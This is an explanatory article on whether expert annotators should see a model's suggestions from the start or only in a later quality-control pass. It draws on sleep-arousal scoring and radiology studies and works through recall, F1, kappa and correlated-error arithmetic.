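# When to consult an AI model in expert annotation: from the start or in a later quality-control pass

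## At what points can a model enter an expert's labelling work?

Expert annotation means labelling data that only trained people can read well. For example, radiologists record the findings in an X-ray, and sleep technicians mark events in a night of brain-wave recordings. Machine-learning models can now suggest many of these labels. Where the expert remains responsible for the result, someone has to decide whether the suggestions appear while the expert is labelling or afterwards, as a check on the expert's labels.

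### Marking arousals in a night of sleep

The running example comes from sleep medicine. Patients with suspected sleep disorders spend a night wired to instruments that record brain waves, muscle tone, breathing and other signals. An expert, called a scorer, then searches the recording by eye for arousals, which are brief shifts of the sleeping brain towards wakefulness. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's rules, as summarised in *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers* (Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues, 2026), require the frequency of the brain waves to change abruptly for at least three seconds, after at least ten seconds of sleep. In rapid-eye-movement sleep, the chin muscles must also tense.

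In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) gave eight professional scorers the same model both at the start of their work and in a later quality-control pass. They report that scorers in clinics usually mark only the moment an arousal begins. The four nights in the experiment each contained roughly 210 to 290 arousals, according to the clinic's own labels.

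Arousal marks matter because other diagnoses depend on them. A hypopnea, a partial drop in airflow during sleep, counts as a breathing event only if the patient's blood oxygen also falls or an arousal accompanies it. Sousa, Teixeira and colleagues (2025), in *Role of arousal in diagnosing sleep apnea in atrial fibrillation patients*, scored 88 heart patients with oxygen as the only test and again with arousals included. Including arousals raised the share with severe sleep apnea from 43.5% to 77.3%. The clinic proposed treatment with a pressurised-air mask to everyone who had at least 15 breathing events an hour, so including arousals changed who was offered treatment. A scorer's occasional mistake is a much smaller change than leaving out arousals altogether, but it can affect treatment in the same way.

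Developers also need the labels to train and test models. Pitkänen and colleagues trained their arousal model on 1,642 labelled nights and tested it on others, including 50 that ten experts had each scored. A model can learn to repeat errors in its training labels, and a wrong label in the test set makes a correct answer count as a mistake.

### Where the model can come in

| Arrangement | What the expert does first | When the model's output appears | What happens next |
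|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Labels everything from the signals | Never | The expert's labels stand |
| Assistance from the start: suggestions | Reads signals and suggestions together | At once | The expert accepts suggestions or adds marks |
| Assistance from the start: pre-annotation | Opens a recording that already contains the model's marks | Before the expert begins | The expert deletes, moves and adds marks |
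| Provisional label, item by item | Labels one item alone | Straight after that item | The expert keeps or revises the label, then takes the next item |
| Quality-control (QC) pass | Labels a whole recording or batch alone | After the last item | The expert goes back through the finished work |
| Independent labels | Labels everything alone | After both sets are complete | Someone compares the two sets |

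Suggestions and pre-annotation look alike on the screen but differ in what happens when the expert does nothing. In the software of Kraft and colleagues, a suggested arousal entered the final record only if the scorer accepted it, and scorers did not have to reject the others. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2022), in *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times*, instead gave 12 technicians recordings that a program had already marked and instructed them to add, delete or edit marks. If a tired scorer skips one of the program's marks, the final record may miss a real arousal under the first design or keep a false one under the second.

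The clearest example of the item-by-item version is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which radiologists checked dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. In the study's two-step version, the radiologist filled in the answers for one image, clicked a button to reveal the model's answers, revised or kept the original answers, and moved on without being able to return. Psychologists have long used the same sequence, which they call a "judge-advisor system". In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants made a prediction and stated their confidence, saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and then answered again.

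Writers on the subject often call all of this "human-first", as opposed to "AI-first". *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) defines human-first work as making a provisional decision before any AI recommendation appears. That definition covers both a provisional label on one X-ray and a quality-control pass over a whole night, but these are different treatments, for at least three reasons.

An expert can see the model's answer after labelling each item, or see the answers only in a quality-control (QC) pass after labelling everything. In the item-by-item procedure, a radiologist who has seen the model's answer on image 1 labels image 2 with some idea of what the model tends to flag, so the model may already have influenced the "unaided" labels from the second item onward. A scorer who finishes the whole night's recording before the QC pass gets no such hints. The item-by-item expert also still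 has the image in mind when the model's answer arrives, while the scorer has to reopen work finished minutes or hours ago. Fogliato and colleagues liken this to recovering from an interruption and expect it to take mental effort. Finally, the item-by-item expert sees every item twice, while the amount of checking in a QC pass depends on whether the expert rereads the whole recording or visits only the places where the model disagrees.

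Scorers have to find each arousal in a continuous recording before they can judge it, so results from tasks with ready-made questions need care when applied to arousal scoring. In *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), 130 lay people answered two well-known brain teasers. Those invited to answer before consulting ChatGPT averaged 66.7%, against 48.8% for those who could consult it straight away and 33.0% for those without it. However, the prepared ChatGPT answers were always correct, and the answer-first group opened about twice as many of them. The experiment supports answering first as a way to make people seek good advice, but it did not test whether answering first protects them from bad advice.

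In independent labelling, unlike in a QC pass, the expert need never revise anything. Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines*, describe a workflow in which two annotators label separately and a reviewer reconciles their labels; a model could take the place of one annotator. They also distinguish between checking after the model's pre-annotation but before human work, after human annotation, and after review. Only two of the 47 papers on annotation quality they surveyed stated when checking took place. Medical research has a similar gap. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, had two people and six language models classify 15 trial records, and found it difficult to determine the order of human and AI from the records.

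### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Suppose the reference labels, which are treated as correct, show ten arousals in a stretch of recording. An expert marks twelve events, and eight of them match the reference. Precision is the share of the expert's marks that match, or 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67. Recall is the share of the reference arousals that the expert marked, or 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, (2 × 0.67 × 0.80) ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73, and it falls sharply if either is poor.

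All three depend on what counts as a match. Kraft and colleagues scored marks against a consensus of experts and accepted any mark within about ten seconds of that consensus. Pitkänen and colleagues accepted any overlap between two events.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If we divide the same stretch into 100 equal slices, with each mark filling one, the expert and reference agree that 8 slices contain an arousal and 86 do not, which makes 94% agreement. But because most slices are empty, two people placing 12 and 10 marks at random would agree on 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 80.4% of them. Kappa divides the agreement achieved above chance by the maximum possible above chance, which gives (0.94 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

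Kappa depends strongly on which slices are counted. If we exclude the 86 empty slices and count only the 14 places that somebody marked, the same marks give a kappa of about −0.24, while F1 does not change.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Measuring accuracy requires knowing where the arousals are, and experts often disagree about this. Pitkänen and colleagues had ten experienced scorers from seven sleep centres independently mark arousals in the same 50 nights. They marked 15,304 places in total, but at least half of the scorers agreed on only 5,111. Nearly four in ten places were marked by only one scorer. Between pairs of scorers, the median second-by-second kappa was 0.46 and the median F1 was 0.57.

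Other groups report very different figures, partly because they measure different things. Kraft and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.11 to 0.12, calculated over clusters of marks, which leaves out the long stretches where everyone agreed that nothing happened. *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.869 for three scorers, using 30-second slices. Those scorers each had at least ten years' experience and had trained together on the rules just beforehand. Their agreement dropped to 0.823 for patients with severe sleep apnea, whose sleep is more broken up.

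When scorers train together, their agreement is somewhat suspect as evidence that their labels are correct. For *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, four scorers from different institutions compared their sleep-stage labels with a lead scorer's, discussed the disagreements and rescored, for up to about four rounds. This makes the labels more consistent, which training a model requires, but it also spreads any habits the lead scorer has.

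Disagreement is usually resolved by a vote. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present when at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it, although kappa among those radiologists was only 0.44 on the images, which had been chosen partly for being contentious. A vote provides an answer to score against, but when the panel splits six to five, it gives little evidence of whether the dog has the finding.

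Kraft and colleagues used two sets of reference labels, each biased in a different direction. The first came from routine care at the clinic, where a single expert had scored each night. The model had learned from labels of this kind, so they favour the model and anyone who follows it. The second was a weighted consensus of nine sets of marks, one from the clinic and one from each of the eight participants working without the model. Each participant's unaided work was therefore part of the standard it was later measured against, which if anything favours working unaided. Assistance showed a benefit on individual events when measured against the clinic's labels, but not against the consensus.

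### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen value or answer on a later judgement. For example, if the model highlights an interval starting at 23:14:20, a scorer who would have put the onset five seconds earlier may accept the model's time unchanged. In a QC pass, the scorer's own first marks can also act as an anchor. The scorers in Kraft and colleagues' experiment added many marks during QC passes and deleted very few, which is consistent with attachment to their earlier work. The software may also have contributed, because it highlighted places to add an arousal, while scorers could only infer from a missing highlight that an existing mark was in doubt. Consulting the model later may therefore replace anchoring on the model's output with anchoring on the scorer's own marks.

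Automation bias means relying on an automated system without enough checking, whether or not it makes a suggestion. It produces omission errors, where the expert misses an event that the model also failed to flag, and commission errors, where the expert accepts a false event because the model flagged it.

One participant in Kraft and colleagues' study, HU-5, was given suggestions from the start, without explanations, and checked only the highlighted places, so any arousal the model had missed would have stayed unmarked. In the QC passes, HU-5 mostly added what the model suggested. Measured against the consensus, correct marks rose from 56 to 75 out of a possible 76, but false marks rose from 156 to 236, and F1 stayed at 0.39. HU-5 was an outlier who marked far more than the other seven participants even when working alone.

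### Accuracy, variation, time and acceptance

Comparisons of the arrangements use four outcomes. Accuracy is how closely the labels match the reference labels, either event by event or in the total count, which is often what a clinician reads. Variation is how much experts differ from one another. Measuring it requires several people to label the same material; the 12 technicians in Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman's study form 66 pairs for each recording. Experts can also differ in their totals. In *Feasibility and acceptance of self-applied home type-II PSG studies*, two certified scorers agreed almost perfectly on breathing events per hour (0.97, where 1 is perfect) but much less on arousals per hour (0.62).

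Studies measure labelling time differently. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman stopped the clock whenever a scorer didn't use the mouse or keyboard for more than a minute, while *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), an experiment on video labelling, counted all the time from loading the video to submitting the labels. For a QC pass, a fair total includes the first, unaided pass as well as the review. Acceptance is whether experts find the help useful and would work with it again. Fogliato and colleagues asked about usefulness after every image. Kraft and colleagues used a questionnaire at the end that covered trust, comfort and whether the scorers preferred help at the start or as a later check.

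## How can the order change the number of errors?

An arousal enters the final record when the expert finds it, or when the model flags it and the expert agrees. The worked cases use simple arithmetic to show how the order of work affects both routes. Their numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

### Recall in the two arrangements

Take a set of recordings with 1,000 real arousals. For a QC pass, let h be the expert's unaided recall, m the share of the expert's misses that the model flags, and a the share of those flags that the expert accepts. Then:

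Recall after a QC pass = h + (1 − h) × m × a

With h = 0.70, the expert working alone finds 700 of the 1,000 arousals and misses 300. If m = 0.80, the model flags 240 of the 300 missed arousals, and if a = 0.60, the expert accepts 144 of the 240. The final record contains 844 arousals, a recall of 0.844.

With assistance from the start there is no unaided pass, so the calculation begins with the model. Let r be the model's recall, s the share of its correct suggestions that the expert accepts, and u the expert's recall among the arousals that the model did not flag. Then:

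Recall with assistance from the start = r × s + (1 − r) × u

With r = 0.90 and s = 0.90, the model flags 900 of the 1,000 arousals and the expert accepts 810 of those. If u = 0.40, the expert also finds 40 of the 100 that the model missed. The total is then 850 of 1,000, or 0.85, which is practically the same as with the QC pass.

Now suppose a weaker model lowers m to 0.50 and r to 0.70, and everything else stays the same. The QC pass gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.79. Assistance from the start gives 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75.

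| | Expert alone | QC pass | From the start | From the start, flagged places only (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.70 | 0.844 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Weaker model | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Most of the QC pass's lead in the second row comes from assuming that an expert with suggestions on the screen searches the rest of the recording a little less well. The row is therefore weak evidence that a weak model belongs in a QC pass and a strong one at the start. Of the 700 arousals that the weaker model flags, the expert would find 550 alone and miss 150. The expert finds 700 alone, so the other 150 are among the 300 that the model does not flag, which is a recall of 0.50. The calculation set u, the recall for these unflagged arousals when suggestions are on the screen, at 0.40. This difference accounts for 30 of the 40 arousals by which the QC pass comes out ahead. The other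 10 come from slightly different rates of accepting the model's help.

With the stronger model, the two results are close because u = 0.40 happens to equal what the expert would achieve alone in the unflagged places, and the acceptance rates are nearly the same. Under these formulas, the order changes recall only if it changes how well the expert searches unflagged places or which suggestions the expert accepts.

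The last column shows the extreme case, in which the expert checks only the places the model marks, as one scorer in Kraft and colleagues' experiment did. With the weaker model, recall falls to 0.63, below the 0.70 that the expert achieves without a model. An expert who works this way and accepts 90% of correct suggestions needs a model with a recall of at least 0.78 to reach 0.70. The same habit does much less harm in a QC pass, because the 700 arousals from the first pass are already marked. Recall can then fall below 0.70 only if the expert deletes correct marks.

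An experiment covered in Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* showed a milder version of the effect. Observers found 81% of targets without software. With it, they found 97% of the targets it marked but only 56% of those it left unmarked. If the unmarked targets were no harder to see than the others, the start formula implies that the marks raise overall recall only when the software marks more than about 61% of targets. Searching first may avoid the problem. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that participants missed fewer targets and raised no more false alarms when they searched each display before the marks appeared.

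### False suggestions and precision

So far the model has made only correct suggestions. Suppose the expert working alone also marks 300 false arousals, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70. The stronger model makes 600 false suggestions, of which 100 coincide with the expert's false marks and 500 fall where the expert marked nothing.

| | Correct marks | False marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
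|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 700 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| QC pass, accepts 20% of new false suggestions | 844 | 400 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| QC pass, accepts 60% of new false suggestions | 844 | 600 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| From the start, flagged places only | 810 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In the third row, the expert accepts false suggestions as readily as correct ones, and F1 ends up slightly lower than with no model. F1 equals twice the number of correct marks, divided by the number of marks plus the number of real events. Adding a batch of marks therefore raises F1 if the share of the batch that is correct exceeds half the current F1, or 35% here. In the second row, 144 of the 244 added marks are correct (59%), and in the third, 144 of 444 (32%). Precision is harder to maintain, because it falls unless the added marks are at least as accurate as the existing ones.

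Kraft and colleagues' scorers ended up almost exactly at the break-even point. Their average recall against the consensus labels rose from 0.69 to 0.84 in the quality-control passes, while precision fell from 0.51 to 0.44, which left F1 at 0.57.

The last row has the highest F1 in the table, although the expert skipped most of the recording. Because they skipped the unflagged places, they made no false marks there, whereas a QC pass that only adds marks keeps all 300 false marks from the first pass. The row assumes that the expert accepts the 100 false suggestions they would have marked anyway, plus 20% of the other 500. The result depends on a strong model, and F1 drops to 0.69 with the weaker model and the same false suggestions. F1 gives misses and false marks equal weight, so a clinic that worries more about missed arousals might still prefer the QC pass, which has 844 correct marks.

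### When the expert and the model miss the same arousals

A QC pass can recover only the expert's misses that the model flags. The share it flags, m, therefore matters more than the model's overall recall, and it can differ widely between models with the same recall. Suppose the expert and the model each find 70% of arousals and the acceptance rate is 0.60. If they find the same 70%, m is 0 and the QC pass adds nothing. If their misses are unrelated, m is 0.70 and recall rises to 0.826. If the model catches everything the expert misses, m is 1 and recall rises to 0.88.

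Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked this out for software that prompts radiologists to look at possible breast cancers. They modelled both orders, and their formula for a reader who sees the prompts at once is the start formula written in terms of misses. When the reader and the software search separately, the chance that both overlook a cancer is:

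Reader's average miss rate × software's average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the expert also tend to be hard for the model. In the first worked case, the expert misses 30% of arousals and the stronger model misses 10%. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss the same 30 or so of the 1,000 arousals. But m = 0.80 means they both miss 60, and the covariance term accounts for the extra 30.

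Improving the software's average performance may therefore achieve very little. Strigini and colleagues imagined a screening programme in which 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult. When the software missed a tenth as many easy cancers, the share of cancers missed by the radiologist and software together fell from 18.9% to 18.7%. Making the same improvement on the difficult cancers instead reduced it to 17.1%, even though they are much rarer, because correct prompts helped the radiologist most with those cancers.

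In practice, software can be poorly suited to a later check. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* examined mammograms that radiologists had read as negative in women later found to have cancer. The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers considered plain misses, but only 5 of the 20 that showed minimal signs. Software like this is good at catching lapses of attention but helps much less with cancers that are hard to see.

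In sleep scoring, arousal models can learn experts' habitual oversights from their training labels, so the model and the expert may both miss the same events. They can also share false marks. When the model flags an event that the expert has wrongly marked, the QC pass gives the expert no reason to reconsider it and may make the expert more confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's information as independent of their own when the two overlap. With moderate overlap, a weak AI leaves such people worse off than having no AI, because they give its agreement too much weight.

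Humans and models make somewhat different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared their answers on topics such as deceptive alignment and bias. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models (0 means the errors are unrelated). A model may therefore be more useful for checking a person's labels than another model's, though the study used questions about AI safety rather than marks in a recording.

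Making errors less correlated may be difficult. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a threshold for error correlation above which a team of a human and a model cannot beat its better member. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), current models did not naturally meet related conditions on real forecasting questions, and prompts designed to make them err differently from people had limited effect.

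### What a second look achieves without the model

In a QC pass, the expert both sees the model's output and looks at the recording again. Some misses come from lapses of attention, and a second look might catch them without any model. Strigini and colleagues distinguish the benefit of repeating an error-prone task from the benefit of adding a checker that tends to fail on different cases.

In the first worked case, recall rose from 0.70 to 0.844. Suppose that an expert who simply reread the recordings would recover 20% of the original misses. Recall would then rise to 0.76 without the model, so the model would account for 8.4 percentage points of the increase rather than 14.4. To measure this, an experiment needs a group of experts who review their finished labels with the suggestions switched off and spend about as long doing so as the group with the model. Kraft and colleagues had no such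 group, so we can't tell how much of the rise in recall came from their model and how much from looking twice.

A QC pass typically finds more real events and adds more false ones, but that doesn't show that the model was responsible either. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a study with no model, in which a second radiologist read 99,013 screening mammograms without knowing the first one's verdict. Per 1,000 women, the number of cancers found rose from 6.2 to 7.0, and the number of false alarms rose from 23.4 to 28.7.

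A second person can also add more than software does. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* describes a Dutch study of 12 radiologists and 300 chest X-rays, in which a single reader found 64% of lung nodules on average. This rose to 67.8% with software as the second reader and to 73.1% with another radiologist. Neither study shows what the same radiologist would gain by looking again, since a different person brings different habits as well as a fresh look.

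The choice of unaided baseline also affects how large the benefit appears. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* compared two baselines for 19 people looking for polyps in colon scans. Observers correctly identified 46.6% of patients with polyps when they read without software in a separate session, and 48.7% when they read unaided just before seeing the software's marks. With the marks, they identified 52.1%. The software's benefit is 5.5 percentage points against the separate session and 3.4 against the back-to-back reading. According to the paper, the two designs are similar enough for researchers to use the cheaper, back-to-back one. But neither baseline includes a second unaided look, so both figures may include some benefit that came from rereading rather than from the software.

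### Checking early in an annotation pipeline

Kothari and colleagues argue for early checks in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They distinguish three points for an additional check: after the model's pre-annotation (T0), after human annotation (T1) and after review (T2).

Their model of how errors survive is a chain of multiplications. Let e₀ be the share of pre-annotations that are wrong, d₁ the share of those errors that the annotator catches, and d₂ the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches. Without an additional check:

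Final error = e₀ × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

A check that catches a share d of the errors reaching it multiplies the final error rate by (1 − d). For example, suppose that 15% of pre-annotations are wrong, the annotator catches 60% of the errors and the reviewer catches half of the rest. The final error rate is 3%. Adding a check that catches half of the errors reaching it lowers the rate to 1.5%, whether the check comes first, in the middle or last.

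In this model, timing changes the final error only if the check catches a larger share of errors at one stage than at another. If the same check caught 70% of errors at T1, the final error would be 0.9%. Kothari and colleagues suggest reasons for a difference in either direction. A model's errors may be systematic and therefore easy to spot at T0. However, the human's labels can be compared with the model's only from T1 onwards, and this comparison may reveal errors that were invisible before. They say they do not know which effect is larger.

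When the detection rates are equal, timing affects only the amount of work. Catching an error at T0 saves the work of annotating and reviewing it, which is already done by T2. False alarms reduce this saving, because rejecting correct pre-annotations at T0 creates unnecessary work.

The model leaves out mistakes that annotators introduce. Average detection rates also hide correlated errors. If the annotator, the reviewer and the automatic check all tend to miss the same subtle mistakes, more of them will survive than the multiplication predicts, wherever the automatic check comes in the order.

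The paper's evidence that timing matters is thin. It includes no experiment, and its cost and quality ratings for 14 possible set-ups come from the team's own experience. The team found no named setting for the timing of checks in the public documentation of six annotation platforms. Together with the paper's survey of research papers, this shows that people rarely discuss timing, but not that early checks work better. The paper also cites a study of 924 annotators in which better instructions improved labels more than additional checks did. It calls the lack of empirical evidence the strongest objection to its position and largely accepts that objection.

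Kothari and colleagues rely mainly on an analogy with software engineering, citing estimates that late fixes cost 4 to 100 times as much as early ones. That rule is in doubt. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) examined 171 software projects and found that later fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort. Their co-author Forrest Shull also led an earlier paper that Kothari and colleagues cite in support of the rule. However, all 171 projects used the same development method, which came from the institute where Nichols and Shull worked, so the result may not apply to less closely managed projects.

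Kothari and colleagues work for Centific, which sells data annotation and quality assurance, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. More importantly, they ask when checks should happen, not when an expert should see a model's suggestions. In all of their set-ups, the model fills in labels before the annotator begins, and an early check inspects those labels before the annotator sees them. A sleep clinic therefore could not use even good evidence for early checks to decide whether to show its scorers the model's suggestions from the start.

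## What happened when sleep experts used the same model at both points?

The experiment by Kraft and colleagues comes closest to the test a sleep clinic would want, because the same eight scorers used the model both from the start and in a later quality-control (QC) pass. They concluded that a QC pass with explanations gives the most accurate results but takes the most time. The extra time is unsurprising, but the gain in accuracy depends on whose labels count as correct, and perhaps also on the recordings, because each condition used a different patient's night.

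### The scorers, the display and the model

All eight scorers had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, and more than half had over ten. Many other experts declined to take part, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expertise. Those who agreed may have been more open to AI than their colleagues, which matters most for the questionnaire results.

The scorers worked remotely while a moderator watched by screen sharing. After a training session, each scored four recordings from the beginning of the night until 1 a.m., about three hours of sleep. They saw the model's suggestions from the start for two recordings and in a later QC pass for the other two. Within each pair, one recording had black-box assistance, which highlights the stretch where an arousal probably begins without explaining why. The other had transparent assistance, which also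 shows the model's confidence at each moment, the threshold for making a suggestion, and plots of the signals that contributed most. Each scorer did the four conditions in random order.

The model is a neural network that reads many of the night's signals together and estimates, moment by moment, how likely an arousal is to be starting. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2024), in *ALPEC*, describe how they trained it on 93 nights from one German clinic. They set its threshold to maximise F2, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

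F2 = (5 × precision × recall) ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

On the two QC recordings, the model had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.81 against the clinic's labels, which gives an F1 of 0.70 and an F2 of 0.76. Swapping precision and recall would leave F1 unchanged but lower F2 to 0.65, because F2 gives recall more weight. The reason for favoring recall was that a scorer can dismiss a false suggestion more easily than find a missed arousal. Still, four of the eight scorers would have preferred a higher threshold, and one of them wanted to draw a few forgotten arousals by hand instead of deleting many false ones.

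The experiment also used some of the nights on which the model performed better. Kraft and colleagues ranked 14 test nights by the model's F2 and used the best one, at 0.91, for the training session. The four nights in the experiment ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. The team skipped two others with a similar F2 because the model made too many false marks on them. On one of the unused nights, the model made 314 false marks and 173 correct ones. Results might be quite different on such a night, and practising on the best night may have led the scorers to trust the model a little too much.

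### How the two sets of reference labels came about

The *ALPEC* paper reports that the clinic's routine labels, the first of the two reference sets, began as arousals marked by software from the maker of the recording equipment. Scorers from the company NRI Medizintechnik then reviewed and adjusted the marks. The clinic's labels were therefore made with assistance from the start, and they may reflect some of the software's tendencies where reviewers left its marks unchanged. NRI also employs some of the scorers in the experiment, who may share its scoring style.

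Two algorithms combined the nine sets of labels into a consensus. The first grouped marks that lay close together in time, using a gap of about ten seconds to separate groups, and set aside any mark that only one person had made. The second estimated which groups were real arousals and how reliable each scorer was. Because these estimates depend on each other, the algorithm weighted the votes by its current estimates of reliability, updated those estimates according to how often each scorer agreed with the result, and repeated the process until the estimates stabilized.

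For a single group of marks, let L be the probability of the observed votes if the arousal is real, and M their probability if it is not. If both possibilities start out equally likely:

Probability that the arousal is real = L ÷ (L + M)

Suppose two scorers mark a place and a third does not. The first two each mark 80% of real arousals and 30% of places without one. The third marks 50% and 10%. The likelihood of these votes is L = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 if the arousal is real and M = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081 if it is not, so the probability that it is real is 0.80. Places with a probability of at least 0.5 enter the consensus. A vote from someone who marks nearly everything counts for little, because that person is almost as likely to mark a place without an arousal as a place with one.

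This method assumes that scorers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for people trained at the same company. The consensus also gives unaided work a small advantage. Rebuilding it for each scorer from the other eight sets would remove that advantage, but the published analysis uses one consensus for everyone.

The two standards differ widely. In the scored parts of the two QC recordings, the clinic's labels contain 160 arousals and the consensus 76. The eight scorers working alone averaged 107 marks.

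### Accuracy before and after the QC pass

| | Average F1 against the clinic's labels | Average F1 against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers after the QC pass | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Model alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The QC pass helped all eight scorers when measured against the clinic's labels, with an average gain of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.075 to 0.20). Measured against the consensus, the average gain was 0.003 (interval −0.030 to 0.037), which rules out a large average benefit on that measure for these scorers on these two nights.

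The ranking also depends on which labels are used as the reference. Against the clinic's labels, the model scores highest, followed by the scorers with help and then the scorers alone. Against the consensus, the model scores lowest, although the difference is too small to be statistically reliable with so few scorers. Much of the model's low score is due to its low threshold. With a stricter threshold, its F1 against the consensus would have been 0.59, but the researchers found that threshold afterwards, using the test nights.

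*Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes significant improvements over unaided human performance. The improvement in F1 is significant only when measured against the clinic's labels, which favour anyone who follows the model.

A consensus F1 of 0.57 is also low for experienced scorers. In the study of ten scorers by Pitkänen and colleagues, the median scorer reached 0.73 against the panel's majority, according to AJMC's *Deep Learning Model Matches Expert Agreement in Sleep Arousal Scoring* (2026). The figures are only roughly comparable, because the studies matched marks differently and Pitkänen's scorers labelled whole nights. Still, the smaller study's consensus is a more neutral reference than the clinic's labels but not a very solid one, because panel members often disagreed with it.

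The model may also have influenced the labels that scorers made without it. Because the order of conditions was random, many scorers had already worked with the model before they labelled a QC recording alone, and all of them had seen it during their training. One scorer wrote of the manual work, "I thought about what the AI would rate now". Scorers also knew that a review with the model would follow, so some may have searched less carefully the first time than they would at work.

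The QC pass made the scorers' results more alike, at least by the clinic's labels. The standard deviation of their F1 scores fell from 0.09 to 0.05 against those labels, but only from about 0.11 to 0.09 against the consensus. Neither figure measures agreement directly, because two people can have the same F1 while marking different arousals. Individual totals also moved closer together for most of the group. Excluding the outlier HU-5, they ranged from 48 to 124 before the QC pass and from 112 to 162 after it. HU-5 went from 212 to 311, further from everyone else.

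### Were the added marks correct?

The results for individual scorers allow a more direct check. Adding up the correct and false marks of all eight, before and after the QC pass, gives:

| | Alone | After the QC pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All marks | 858 | 1,232 | +374 |
| Correct by the clinic's labels | 461 | 700 | +239 |
| False by the clinic's labels | 397 | 532 | +135 |
| Correct by the consensus | 407 | 508 | +101 |
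| False by the consensus | 451 | 724 | +273 |

The QC pass added a net 374 marks, of which 64% were correct by the clinic's labels but only 27% by the consensus. HU-5 contributed 99 of these marks, but excluding HU-5 changes the shares only slightly, to 68% and 30%.

For some scorers, the two standards give almost completely different results. HU-1 added 31 marks, of which 22 were correct by the clinic's labels and 2 by the consensus. This scorer had already found 62 of the 76 consensus arousals alone, so there were few left to find, and F1 against the consensus fell from 0.70 to 0.61. HU-8, the most cautious of the eight, had marked only 48 places. The QC pass raised that to 132 and improved F1 from 0.29 to 0.61 against the clinic's labels and from 0.56 to 0.62 against the consensus. An expert who marks too little has more to gain from a model that marks too much, but HU-2 had also missed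 almost half of the consensus arousals and gained nothing by that standard.

The totals suggest that scorers could, to some extent, tell correct suggestions from false ones, although Kraft and colleagues infer from the consensus results that they generally could not. Working alone, the eight scorers missed consensus arousals 201 times in total. The model overlooked only 3 of the 76 consensus arousals, so it must have flagged at least 177 of those 201 misses. The scorers recovered 101, which is 50% to 57% of the misses that the model flagged.

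The model also made 137 false suggestions, and all eight scorers saw them, so there were 1,096 chances to accept one. Some matched false marks the scorer had already made, but at least 664 must have been new. The scorers accepted 273, or 25% to 41% of the new ones. This estimate ignores the few deletions and assumes that every added mark was an accepted suggestion. If it is roughly right, the scorers favoured the correct suggestions, but new false ones outnumbered new correct ones by at least three to one, so most of what they accepted was still false. A stricter threshold might have improved the QC pass more than better judgement by the scorers would have.

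Removing false marks would also have helped, but scorers rarely did it. Only one scorer deleted any marks with black-box assistance, and half deleted none with transparent assistance. Some of the 374 added marks may have come from the second look alone, which the study did not test separately.

### Comparing the QC pass with help from the start

The results so far compare using the model in a QC pass with not using it at all. The comparison with help from the start can use only the clinic's labels, because nobody in the experiment labelled the other two recordings unaided. To allow for some recordings being harder than others, Kraft and colleagues divided the scorers' F1 by the model's F1 on the same recording. They call the result relative F1.

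| Condition | Scorers' average F1 | Model's F1 | Relative F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, black-box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |
| From the start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |
| QC pass, black-box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
| QC pass, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |

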